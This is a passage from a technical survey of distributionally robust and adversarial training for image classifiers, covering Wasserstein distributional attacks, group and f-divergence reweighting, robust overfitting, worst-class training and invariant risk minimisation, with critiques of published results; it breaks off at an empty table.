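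Their illustration on artificial data is less convincing. They trained a small network on three clusters of points with a perturbation radius of 1, then attacked it with a radius of 2. Soft-ball training gave 82.6% robust accuracy and hard-ball training 74.5%. But the penalty weight $\lambda$ went to zero whatever its starting value, and with $\lambda=0$ nothing pulls a point back towards its original position. Twenty steps of 0.1 can then move it by 2 in each coordinate, the radius of the test attack, so the soft-ball network was probably trained on perturbations about as large as those in the test.

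Something similar may explain the paper's most striking results. On MNIST, TRADES networks trained at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 and attacked with PGD at 0.4 kept 94.5% accuracy with the soft ball and 0.6% with the hard one. PGD overestimated the soft-ball network's robustness even at 0.3, where accuracy was 96.9% under PGD and 92.2% under AutoAttack, and the paper gives no AutoAttack results for larger radii. On CIFAR-10, TRADES showed a much smaller difference when the PGD radius was raised to 20/255, scoring 10.9% with the soft ball and 9.1% with the hard one.

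Bui and colleagues also tried the fixed-penalty method of Sinha and colleagues and did not get reasonable performance from it.

### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

One defence against the distributional attack is to run it during training. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) do this with TRADES in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They find the altered images with the rectified loss over a 2-Wasserstein ball, then update the weights with cross-entropy. The rectified loss would not work for the weight update because it is flat on exactly the images that the network needs to learn.

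A shared budget is awkward to train with. The typical gradient $\Upsilon$ depends on the whole training set and changes whenever the weights do. Bai and colleagues estimate it from a random tenth of the training images before each batch and give the batch its own budget,

$$\varepsilon_B=\varepsilon\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon},$$

where $\Upsilon_B$ is the same quantity computed on the batch. Batches with steeper losses get more. A 20-step attack then shares $\varepsilon_B$ among the images of the batch.

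Training from scratch this way would take a lot of computation, so they fine-tuned five networks from RobustBench for up to 20 epochs, using 40,000 of the original CIFAR-10 training images. They first perturbed each network slightly. They either added noise to all the weights and trained every layer, or randomised the last layer and trained only that. They kept the epoch that did best on 10,000 held-out images, which guards against robust overfitting, where robust accuracy falls on test data while still rising on training data. The table shows the best of eight configurations for each network, under $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255 with 20 PGD steps.

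| Network | Images added before fine-tuning | Clean | Pointwise PGD | Distributional PGD, $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, original TRADES (2019) | none | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (2024) | none | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2020) | external photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
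| WideResNet-28-10 (2023), 200 epochs | 20 million generated | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2023), 2,400 epochs | 20 million generated | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Distributional accuracy rises by between 1 and 10 points for all five networks, but all five lose clean accuracy. Pointwise robustness falls by between 1.4 and 3.1 points for the three networks trained with extra images and is maintained only for the other two, although Bai and colleagues write in the abstract that the method maintains it. They attribute the drop to fine-tuning on a small data set after training on a huge one, and suggest training from scratch on a loss that combines both kinds of attack.

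The paper reports no AutoAttack results for the fine-tuned networks, so it is unclear whether the pointwise gains hold under that attack. The original TRADES network scores 57.05% under this 20-step PGD attack and 53.08% under AutoAttack, a difference of about four points, which is larger than the gain of 2.9. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (2020), which concerns attacks that fall unevenly on different examples, shows how such a gain can almost disappear under a different attack. Its method raised one of TRADES's robustness scores from 33.36 to 36.36 under 20-step PGD, but only from 25.64 to 25.70 when the attack used a loss based on the margin between classes.

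The distributional gains are larger, but they were measured with the same kind of attack that the networks trained on, and the calculation above shows how far that attack can be from the worst case. No control networks had the same extra training with pointwise perturbations, so part of the improvement in the first two rows could come from 20 more epochs of any adversarial training.

### Whether real attackers share a budget

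The case for a shared budget rests mainly on uncertainty about data. Bai and colleagues (2023) borrow a distinction from economics between risk and Knightian uncertainty. Risk is the randomness built into a process, such as the random starting weights of a network, while uncertainty concerns how well the data set describes reality. A ball of distributions around the data set is a natural way to express doubt about the whole set, and there is no reason to assume that every image is wrong by the same amount. A dirty camera lens, for instance, changes some photographs a lot and others hardly at all.

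However, this argument requires a radius that covers the distance between a set of training photographs and the true distribution, and 8/255 is far too small. Bai and colleagues use a bound under which the training set lies further than $\varepsilon$ from the true distribution with probability at most $K\exp(-KN\varepsilon^n)$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $K$ is a constant that depends on $n$ and $p$. For CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, the product $N\varepsilon^n$ is about $10^{-4614}$, so the bound is vacuous unless $K$ is astronomically large.

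The shared budget is hard to justify as a model of an attacker. Perturbations are usually limited because a person or a filter might notice them, and both inspect images one at a time. With $p=2$ and a radius of 8/255, an attacker who leaves three quarters of the images alone may change the rest by 16/255 each, but leaving those images alone doesn't make the larger changes harder to notice. An attacker who wants to get a single image past a classifier has no other images from which to shift budget. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network and has the whole labelled test set before choosing any perturbation.

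A shared budget would suit an attacker, such as a spammer, who submits thousands of items, needs only some to succeed and has a limit on the total alteration. But that limit comes from money or effort, and the largest change to any pixel is a poor measure of either.

When the goal is to count errors, a defender also learns little from the distributional test that pointwise tests can't show. Let $r_i$ be the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify image $i$. Pointwise accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of images with $r_i>r$. The best distributional attack flips images in increasing order of $r_i$ until the average of $r_i^p$ reaches $\varepsilon^p$. The same distances determine both results, so anyone who runs AutoAttack at several radii can estimate how well a distributional attacker would do. They also learn how large a change to a single image has to be before the network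 fails.

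## Reweighting examples and groups, alone and with adversarial training

Wasserstein DRO allows the images themselves to change, while other common forms of DRO change only how much each image counts in training. Reweighting alone gives no protection against adversarial examples, so several methods apply it to images that PGD has already perturbed. There it can reduce overfitting or improve results on the classes where adversarial training does worst, but the evidence that it raises overall robust accuracy is weak.

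### Changing the weights of existing examples

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the same point:

$$D_f(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_P\Big[f\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, and $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL divergence. Like a KL ball, an f-divergence ball around a training set contains only reweighted versions of it. If the set has $n$ examples with losses $L_1,\dots,L_n$, then $Q$ is just a list of weights, and the worst-case loss in a ball of radius $\rho$ is

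$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_iL_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(nw_i)\le\rho,\quad \sum_{i=1}^n w_i=1,\quad w_i\ge0 .$$

For the KL divergence, the worst weights are exponential in the loss:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(L_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(L_j/T)} .$$

The temperature $T$ depends on $\rho$, and a larger ball means a lower temperature.

Take four images with losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.60. At $T=1$, the weights are about 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.68, and the objective rises to 1.41. These weights correspond to a KL radius of about 0.41. The fourth image's weight is 0.29 at $T=10$ and 0.93 at $T=0.5$. The training program recomputes the weights as the losses change and takes each gradient step on the weighted loss.

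The objective cannot exceed 2.0, the largest loss in the data, however small $T$ becomes. Its value would be the same even if a tiny perturbation could raise the first image's loss from 0.1 to 3.0.

### When reweighting returns the ERM classifier

Reweighting individual examples helps less than one might expect, even for ordinary changes of distribution. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove three results about this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*

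The simplest case is classification error, where every mistake has loss 1 and every correct answer has loss 0. The adversary can raise the error only by shifting weight from correct answers to mistakes, so the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error rate. In a KL ball with $\rho=0.5$, a classifier with 10% ordinary error has a worst-case error of about 50%, and one with 20% has about 66%. Provided the better classifier's worst-case error is below 100%, both measures rank two classifiers the same way, so choosing a model by its worst-case error is the same as choosing it by its ordinary error.

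For the smoother losses used to train networks, such as cross-entropy, Hu and colleagues show that DRO has a solution that predicts the most probable label for every input, just as ERM does. The result assumes that the learner knows the true distribution and may choose any measurable classifier, and that $f$ is differentiable. Such a classifier does not have to trade accuracy on one input against accuracy on another. The adversary also cannot make the less probable label the better prediction, because if the classifier predicted that label, the more probable one would have the higher loss and would gain weight.

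With limited data and a limited model, the equivalence is looser. For classifiers with a single numerical output, as in two-class problems, every stationary point of the reweighted objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. Reweighting can therefore produce a different classifier from ERM with the original loss, but the steeper loss mainly makes training more sensitive to outliers and mislabelled examples. In the experiments, which used linear classifiers, reweighting raised the ordinary error on MNIST from 10.0% to 11.5%.

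Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's freedom to reweight each example separately, and propose reweighting whole groups instead. On a letter-recognition task with classes as groups, this lowered worst-case error under changes in class frequency from 36.6% with ERM to 22.5%, but raised ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

### Group DRO

Group DRO takes this idea to deep networks. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of $m$ known groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group:

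$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train with a smoothed version of this maximum. The program keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. When it draws an example with loss $L$ from group $g$, it multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step on that example, scaled by $q_g$. For example, if two groups have equal weights, $\eta=0.1$ and the loss is 2.0, the weight of the example's group rises from 0.50 to 0.55. A group with persistently high losses therefore gains influence gradually, which makes training more stable than jumping to whichever group is currently worst. The method adds less than 5% to the computation.

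The method needs a group label for every training example, though not for test inputs. In the Waterbirds data set, the groups combine the type of bird with the background. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. A network can reach high average accuracy by relying on the background and still misclassify waterbirds on land. CelebA, a data set of celebrity photographs, has a similar correlation between hair colour and gender.

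| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual weight penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual weight penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| ERM, strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

With the usual penalty on large weights, group DRO makes no difference on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues explain that a large network can fit every training example, so its loss is close to zero even in the worst group and group DRO has nothing to improve. A penalty thousands of times stronger, or stopping training early, prevents the perfect fit. The network must then make some errors, and group DRO keeps them from being concentrated in the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that unregularised group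 DRO does no better than ERM, although it did 17 points better on Waterbirds.

### Why new weights do not stop an attack

The same argument shows why neither f-divergence DRO nor group DRO is a defence against adversarial examples. A network with zero loss on every training image minimises the reweighted objective for all possible weights, however it classifies images 8/255 away. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks come close to zero training loss, yet attacks at that radius reduce their accuracy to zero.

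Regularisation does not fix this, because although it lets the reweighting affect training, the losses are still computed on unperturbed images. Group labels do not help either, because an attacker can perturb a waterbird on water as easily as one on land.

### Reweighting attacked images

The obvious remedy is to perturb each image first and compute the weights from the losses after the attack. Suppose that an attack changes the four losses from the earlier example as follows, with $T=1$ throughout:

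| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | |
| Weight from clean loss | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| Loss after attack | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | |
| Weight from loss after attack | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 2.60 |

The second image, which looks easy until someone attacks it, now gets the largest weight. Plain adversarial training would weight all four images equally, and the average loss would be 1.6.

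Birrell and Ebrahimi derive a scheme of this kind from a single ambiguity set. Their transport-regularised divergence measures how hard it is to turn $P$ into $Q$ in two stages, by reweighting $P$ into an intermediate distribution $R$ and then moving the mass of $R$ to form $Q$:

$$D^c(Q\|P)=\inf_R\big\{D(R\|P)+C(R,Q)\big\}.$$

$D$ is an information divergence, such as KL, and $C$ is the transport cost. The two stages share one budget $\rho$, so the adversary can spend it on whichever does more damage. With the KL divergence, the dual formula is

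$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\big(\phi_\lambda(x_i,y_i)/\lambda\big)\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\phi_\lambda$ is the highest loss near the image after the transport penalty, as in Wasserstein DRO. The Wasserstein formula takes the plain average of $\phi_\lambda$, while this one takes an exponential average that favours the largest values. The multiplier $\lambda$ now has two roles, as the price of moving an image and as the temperature of the weights. With another family, the α-divergences, an image gets a weight of exactly zero while its loss is below a threshold that changes during training. The network then ignores images that it already handles well under attack, until their losses rise again. These changes add at most one more number to learn, so training takes hardly any longer.

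On CIFAR-10, Birrell and Ebrahimi added the reweighting to three kinds of adversarial training and kept each one's transport cost as it was:

| Training | Clean, without → with reweighting | AutoAttack, without → with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, soft ball | 81.7% → 80.3% | 48.4% → 48.6% |
| TRADES, hard ball | 80.8% → 80.8% | 49.1% → 51.8% |
| MART, hard ball | 81.9% → 81.0% | 48.2% → 50.6% |

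The comparison behind the gains of two to three points for TRADES and MART is weak, because Birrell and Ebrahimi copied those two baselines from the paper by Bui and colleagues and reran only the soft-ball PGD baseline. Reweighting added 0.2 points to that rerun baseline. The rerun scored 48.4%, while Bui and colleagues had reported 44.8% for the same method. This difference of 3.6 points between implementations is larger than any of the gains in the table. On CIFAR-100, reweighting improved soft-ball PGD more, from 41.9% to 43.8%, but lowered clean accuracy by 3 points.

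### Robust overfitting

Reweighting might also help with robust overfitting. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images typically starts to fall soon after the first cut in the learning rate (which scales each weight update), whereas networks in ordinary training can usually keep fitting the training set without losing test accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Rice, Wong and Kolter with bringing the problem to wide attention in 2020 and finding that the usual remedies for overfitting do no better than stopping early. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that robust overfitting also occurs in soft-ball training.

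Liu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to sampling error, since the training set is only a sample from the true distribution. They give the adversary separate budgets for moving images and for changing the distribution afterwards:

$$\mathcal U=\big\{Q:\ W_p(P_n,R)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{KL}(R\|Q)\le\rho\ \text{ for some }R\big\}.$$

$P_n$ is the training set, $\varepsilon$ covers attack noise, and $\rho$ covers sampling error. In practice, the program finds perturbed images with soft-ball training's attack and then computes the worst-case weights within each batch. The KL divergence here takes its arguments in the opposite order from the earlier one, so the weights follow a different formula, in which each weight is inversely proportional to the gap between the image's loss and a ceiling that depends on $\rho$. At the default $\rho=0.1$, losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and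 2.0 would give the fourth image a weight of about 0.47.

The direction of the divergence also means that the loss the algorithm minimises can be well below the loss in the theorem. $Q$ must cover everything in $R$, but it may put extra mass elsewhere. With $\rho=0.1$, up to 9.5% of its mass may be on arbitrary images. The algorithm leaves these out and reweights only the images in the batch.

The theorem says that, with high probability, the expected loss under attack on new data is at most the worst-case training loss with a slightly larger transport budget, $\varepsilon+\sigma$. For $p=1$, the probability of failure is at most

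$$e^{-n\rho}\Big(\frac4s\Big)^{m},\qquad s=\frac{\sigma}{\text{diameter}+1},$$

where the diameter is the largest distance between two possible inputs, and $m$ is the number of balls of radius $s$ needed to cover all of them. With pixel values between 0 and 1, $\sigma=8/255$ and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the bound falls below 1 only if $m$ is at most about 900. One ball holds only images within 8/255 of each other, which different photographs almost never are, so covering the training images alone would take tens of thousands of balls. Liu and colleagues argue that real images vary in only about 26 dimensions, which makes $m$ smaller than it would otherwise be. That is still far from enough, so the guarantee is empty for CIFAR-10 at these settings.

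The experiments are more informative. Each number below is an average over three runs of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, with a ten-step PGD attack at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. "Best" is the highest robust test accuracy during training. HR is an earlier method by Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys that also combines adversarial training with protection against sampling error.

| Network | Training | Clean | Final robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
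|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 84.80% | 45.16% | 52.91% |
| ResNet-18 | PGD, soft ball | 83.87% | 46.60% | 53.23% |
| ResNet-18 | HR | 83.95% | 47.32% | 51.23% |
| ResNet-18 | Liu and colleagues | 83.34% | 48.58% | 51.95% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 86.51% | 48.81% | 55.64% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, soft ball | 85.99% | 49.01% | 55.82% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | HR | 84.89% | 48.45% | 52.45% |
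| WideResNet-28-10 | Liu and colleagues | 84.52% | 51.26% | 53.87% |

The new method loses much less accuracy by the end of training than PGD training does. On the ResNet-18, accuracy falls 3.4 points from best to final, compared with 7.8 for PGD training. But the new method's best checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, is 1.0 point worse than PGD training's best on the ResNet-18 and 1.8 points worse on the WideResNet. On CIFAR-100, the new method also has higher final accuracy than PGD training (23.09% against 21.87%) but lower best accuracy (28.95% against 29.37%). Anyone who chooses the best checkpoint by attacking held-out images during training would do better with plain PGD training, which also takes about 11% less time per epoch.

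Liu and colleagues also report that, on the ResNet-18, their method scores 44.06% under AutoAttack and PGD training scores 41.62%. These results must come from the end of training, because the same PGD-trained networks score only 42.86% under a 200-step PGD attack, about ten points below their best score under a ten-step attack. The baseline had therefore already overfitted. PGD training with a larger radius of 12/255 also closes the gap, reaching 44.48% under AutoAttack at 8/255, though its clean accuracy fell to 79.55%.

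Reweighting reduces robust overfitting, but in these tests it did not produce a more robust network than early stopping. With TRADES, which overfits less, the best accuracies with and without the method were almost identical, at 53.58% and 53.54%.

### Logistic regression with two Wasserstein balls

Sampling error is easier to study in logistic regression, where the worst perturbation has a formula and nobody needs PGD. With labels $y=\pm1$ and weights $\beta$, an attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can lower the score $y\beta^\top x$ by at most $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The loss under attack is therefore

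$$\log\big(1+\exp(-y\beta^\top x+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)\big).$$

If the score is 2, the $\ell_\infty$ radius is 8/255 and the absolute values of the weights sum to 30, the attack lowers the score to 1.06 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.30.

*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) minimises the worst-case expected value of this loss over a 1-Wasserstein ball around the training data. The ball represents uncertainty about the true distribution, in addition to the attack. Distributions in the ball may also change labels, which the hard ε-ball of adversarial training never allows. Each label change adds a fixed amount to the Wasserstein distance. A standard solver can solve the resulting convex problem exactly. If the amount added per label change were infinite, the problem would reduce to adversarial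 training plus a penalty on the size of $\beta$.

A ball large enough to contain the true distribution also contains many implausible ones. When a second data set is available, such as synthetic data or data from a similar source, Selvi and colleagues draw a ball around that as well and protect only against distributions in both balls. Training against this smaller set is less conservative, and the set still contains the true distribution if both radii are large enough. Finding the exact solution is NP-hard even when each data set has a single example, so they solve a convex approximation in which the second data set can always be ignored if it doesn't help.

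They tested this on telling 1s from 7s, with 1,000 MNIST training images and 1,000 digits by other writers as the second data set. These are average error rates over 25 repetitions:

| Attack | ERM | Adversarial training | Adversarial training on both data sets | One ball | Two balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.55% | 1.55% | 1.19% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 99.93% | 3.36% | 2.54% | 2.40% | 2.12% |
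| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 100.00% | 2.60% | 2.38% | 2.20% | 1.95% |

Two balls gave the lowest error in every row and on all ten of the paper's small non-image data sets. But adversarial training provides nearly all of the protection against attacks, cutting the error under the $\ell_\infty$ attack from 100% to 2.60%. Adding one ball reduces the error by 59% without an attack and by only 15% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, so the ball seems to compensate for having too little data more than it defends against attacks. Since the ball acts much like a weight penalty, adversarial training with an ordinary weight penalty would have been a useful baseline, but the comparison doesn't include it.

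The method does not extend to deep networks, because it depends on the formula for the worst perturbation. Selvi and colleagues suggest using it to train the last layer of a network, but an attacker's changes to the pixels can cause much larger changes in that layer's inputs.

### Treating classes as groups

Reweighting helps most clearly when the goal is to protect the weakest class. Average robust accuracy hides large differences between classes. *GF-Score* (2026) credits Benz and co-workers with first documenting gaps of over 30 percentage points, which occur even when every class has the same number of training images. These gaps matter if an attacker can choose the target, because a system that reads most road signs reliably under attack is still unsafe if it fails on one.

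Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, short for worst-class adversarial training, apply the idea of group DRO with classes as the groups:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{k\in\{0,1,\dots,K\}}R_k(\theta).$$

$R_k$ is the expected loss under attack in class $k$, and $R_0$ is the loss over all classes together. Since an average is never larger than the worst class's loss, including $R_0$ does not change the maximum. It does guarantee the overall loss a share of the weight during training. After each epoch, the weight of class $k$ becomes proportional to

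$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{i}L_k^{\text{val}}(\theta_i)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the epochs so far and $L_k^{\text{val}}$ is the class's TRADES loss on held-out images. If $\eta=0.1$ and one class's loss exceeds another's by 0.5 in each of 20 epochs, its weight ends up 2.7 times as large. Using held-out images avoids the difficulty that Sagawa and colleagues found, because a network that has memorised the training set still has a high loss on them in its weak classes.

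These are the CIFAR-10 results at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. FRL and cost-sensitive learning are earlier methods for evening out the classes.

| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.11% | 48.64% | 21.7% |
| ResNet-18 | FRL, stronger version | 80.69% | 45.94% | 26.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Cost-sensitive learning | 76.29% | 40.32% | 29.2% |
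| ResNet-18 | WAT | 80.98% | 46.04% | 30.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.51% | 51.22% | 20.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | WAT | 83.71% | 49.12% | 30.7% |

On the ResNet-18, WAT raises worst-class accuracy by 8.4 points over TRADES and lowers the average by 2.6. TRADES's weakest class gains at least 84 correctly classified images out of its 1,000 test images, and the other nine classes lose at least 344 in total. WAT beats cost-sensitive learning by only nine images in the worst class, which could be chance, but its average is almost six points higher. A smaller $\eta$ of 0.05 gives a smaller gain and a smaller loss, with 28.1% in the worst class and 47.05% on average. At $\eta=0.5$, the worst class is only one point higher than with the setting in the table, and the average falls to 43.98%.

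Li and Liu also prove a bound on the worst-class loss, but it uses each class's loss from the epoch in which that class did best. A single network may not perform that well on all classes, so the measured accuracies are better evidence.

Later methods favour weak classes in different ways. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) stays closest to DRO and derives a formula for the worst-case class weights instead of updating them gradually. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes other methods that adjust the training settings for each class or penalise the variance between classes. It also cites a finding that raising average robustness by training with a larger perturbation radius makes the classes more uneven.

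Accuracy on the worst class is hard to measure when a dataset has many classes. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so one more correct image raises a class's accuracy by a full percentage point. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) therefore reports accuracy on the worst tenth of the classes instead. In Li and Liu's CIFAR-100 test, the TRADES network correctly classified one of the 100 test images in its worst class under AutoAttack.

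## What invariant risk minimisation assumes and which perturbations it ignores

While group DRO balances the losses of known groups, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the differences between groups, or environments, to identify patterns the model should ignore. It can reject a pattern only if the pattern's relation to the label changes between training environments. The model can therefore still rely on a pattern that predicts the label equally well in every training environment, even if an attacker can reverse that pattern with a tiny perturbation.

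### The objective and its penalty

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) start from photographs of cows and camels, where a network may learn to recognise the grass or sand instead of the animal. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The usual practice of pooling and shuffling the photographs hides this difference. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the two sets separate, because the change from 80% to 90% is a sign that the link between grass and cows is unstable.

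IRM divides the network into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$ on top of it. With $R_e$ for the expected loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e .$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in each environment. For squared loss and cross-entropy, the best classifier predicts the average label for given features. The same features must therefore have the same average label in every environment where they occur.

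Reweighting the environments does not achieve this. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a model that minimises the worst loss over the environments is also a stationary point of some weighted average of their losses. If grass helps predict the label in both countries, using it also lowers every weighted average of the two countries' losses.

The exact problem is hard to solve because every change to $\Phi$ changes the best classifier in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ output the prediction itself and fixes the classifier as multiplication by $w=1$:

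$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

If scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$, the gradient is not zero and the penalty is positive. The constant $\lambda$ weights this penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. The colour matches the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment.

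| Training | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM relies on colour and does far worse than chance when the correlation between colour and label reverses at test time. IRMv1 has lower training accuracy than ERM, but its test accuracy is within about 6 points of a greyscale network's.

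*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows how the penalty does this in a simplified version. It replaces each image with two numbers, $X_1=\pm1$ for the shape and $X_2=\pm1$ for the colour, and uses half the squared error as the loss. For a model that predicts $cX_2$, the gradient in the penalty is $c^2-c\,m_e$, where $m_e$ is the average product of $X_2$ and the label. This average is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. With $c=0.6$, the gradient is zero in the first environment but $-0.12$ in the second, and only $c=0$ makes it zero in both. For shape, the average is 0.5 in both environments, so predicting $0.5X_1$ incurs no penalty.

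The 66.9% figure overstates how well IRMv1 would do in practice. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a real user would not have. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared loss, IRMv1 usually beat ERM, but selecting the network by its training objective would have led to a higher test loss than always outputting zero.

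### What the environments have to provide

The coloured digits are constructed to meet the assumptions of IRM. Shape has the same relation to the label in every environment, while colour's relation to the label changes, and two environments are enough to distinguish the two features.

Ordinary data may not come divided into suitable environments. Two random halves of a data set have the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't show which correlations are stable. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation. Some later methods try to learn the split. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) explains that *ZIN*, for instance, infers it using auxiliary information.

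IRM can do well on text when the training environments are suitable. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in three collections of reviews, news articles and film descriptions. One shortcut was a word that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. Across nine combinations of data set and shortcut type, IRMv1 beat ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 points on test data with the shortcut reversed, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM on data like the training data. The team trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which is easier than training a whole network. They also cite earlier work on a language task in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when researchers built the environments around a known bias.

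Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments IRM needs. In their model, each input mixes two groups of hidden features. Given the label $y=\pm1$, the features follow

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_c,\sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2I).$$

The mean and variance of the invariant features $z_c$ are the same in every environment, while those of the environmental features $z_e$ vary. If the input is a linear function of $z_c$ and $z_e$, IRM recovers the best invariant classifier when there are more environments than environmental features. With as many or fewer environments, the solution generally relies on environmental features too.

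For example, take two environmental features with variance 1 and means $(3,1)y$ in one training environment and $(1,3)y$ in the other, where $y$ is the label. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has mean $4y$ and variance 2 in both environments, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. Adding the sum to the invariant features also lowers the loss, so the IRM objective favours using it. In a test environment with means $(-3,-1)y$, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment with means $(3,3)y$ would have revealed the problem, because no weighted combination of the two features has the same relation to the label in all three.

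With one unstable feature, such as colour, two environments can be enough. For photographs, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more environmental features than environments.

"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" gives a more pessimistic result for nonlinear mixing than for linear mixing. It constructs a model that matches the best invariant classifier on nearly all the training data and acts like ERM on the rest. With 1,000 environmental features, the rest can be as little as 3 examples in $10^{14}$, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny and no realistic training set would reveal the difference. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, the model acts like ERM on almost every input. If the correlations between the environmental features and the label reverse strongly enough there, its error can exceed 95%.

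The theorem shows that a model can have a near-zero penalty and still perform poorly in a distant environment, but it does not show that training would find such a model. Risk extrapolation (REx), a method by Krueger and co-workers that penalises the variance of the losses across environments, has the same weakness.

### When the penalty misses an unstable feature

IRMv1 can fail even with unlimited data and as many environments as one likes. Kamath and colleagues show this by changing the error rates in the two-number version of the coloured digits. Shape now disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and colour 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test. These are the losses, where the last column but one is the limit of IRMv1 as $\lambda$ grows:

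| Environment | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1, large $\lambda$ | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
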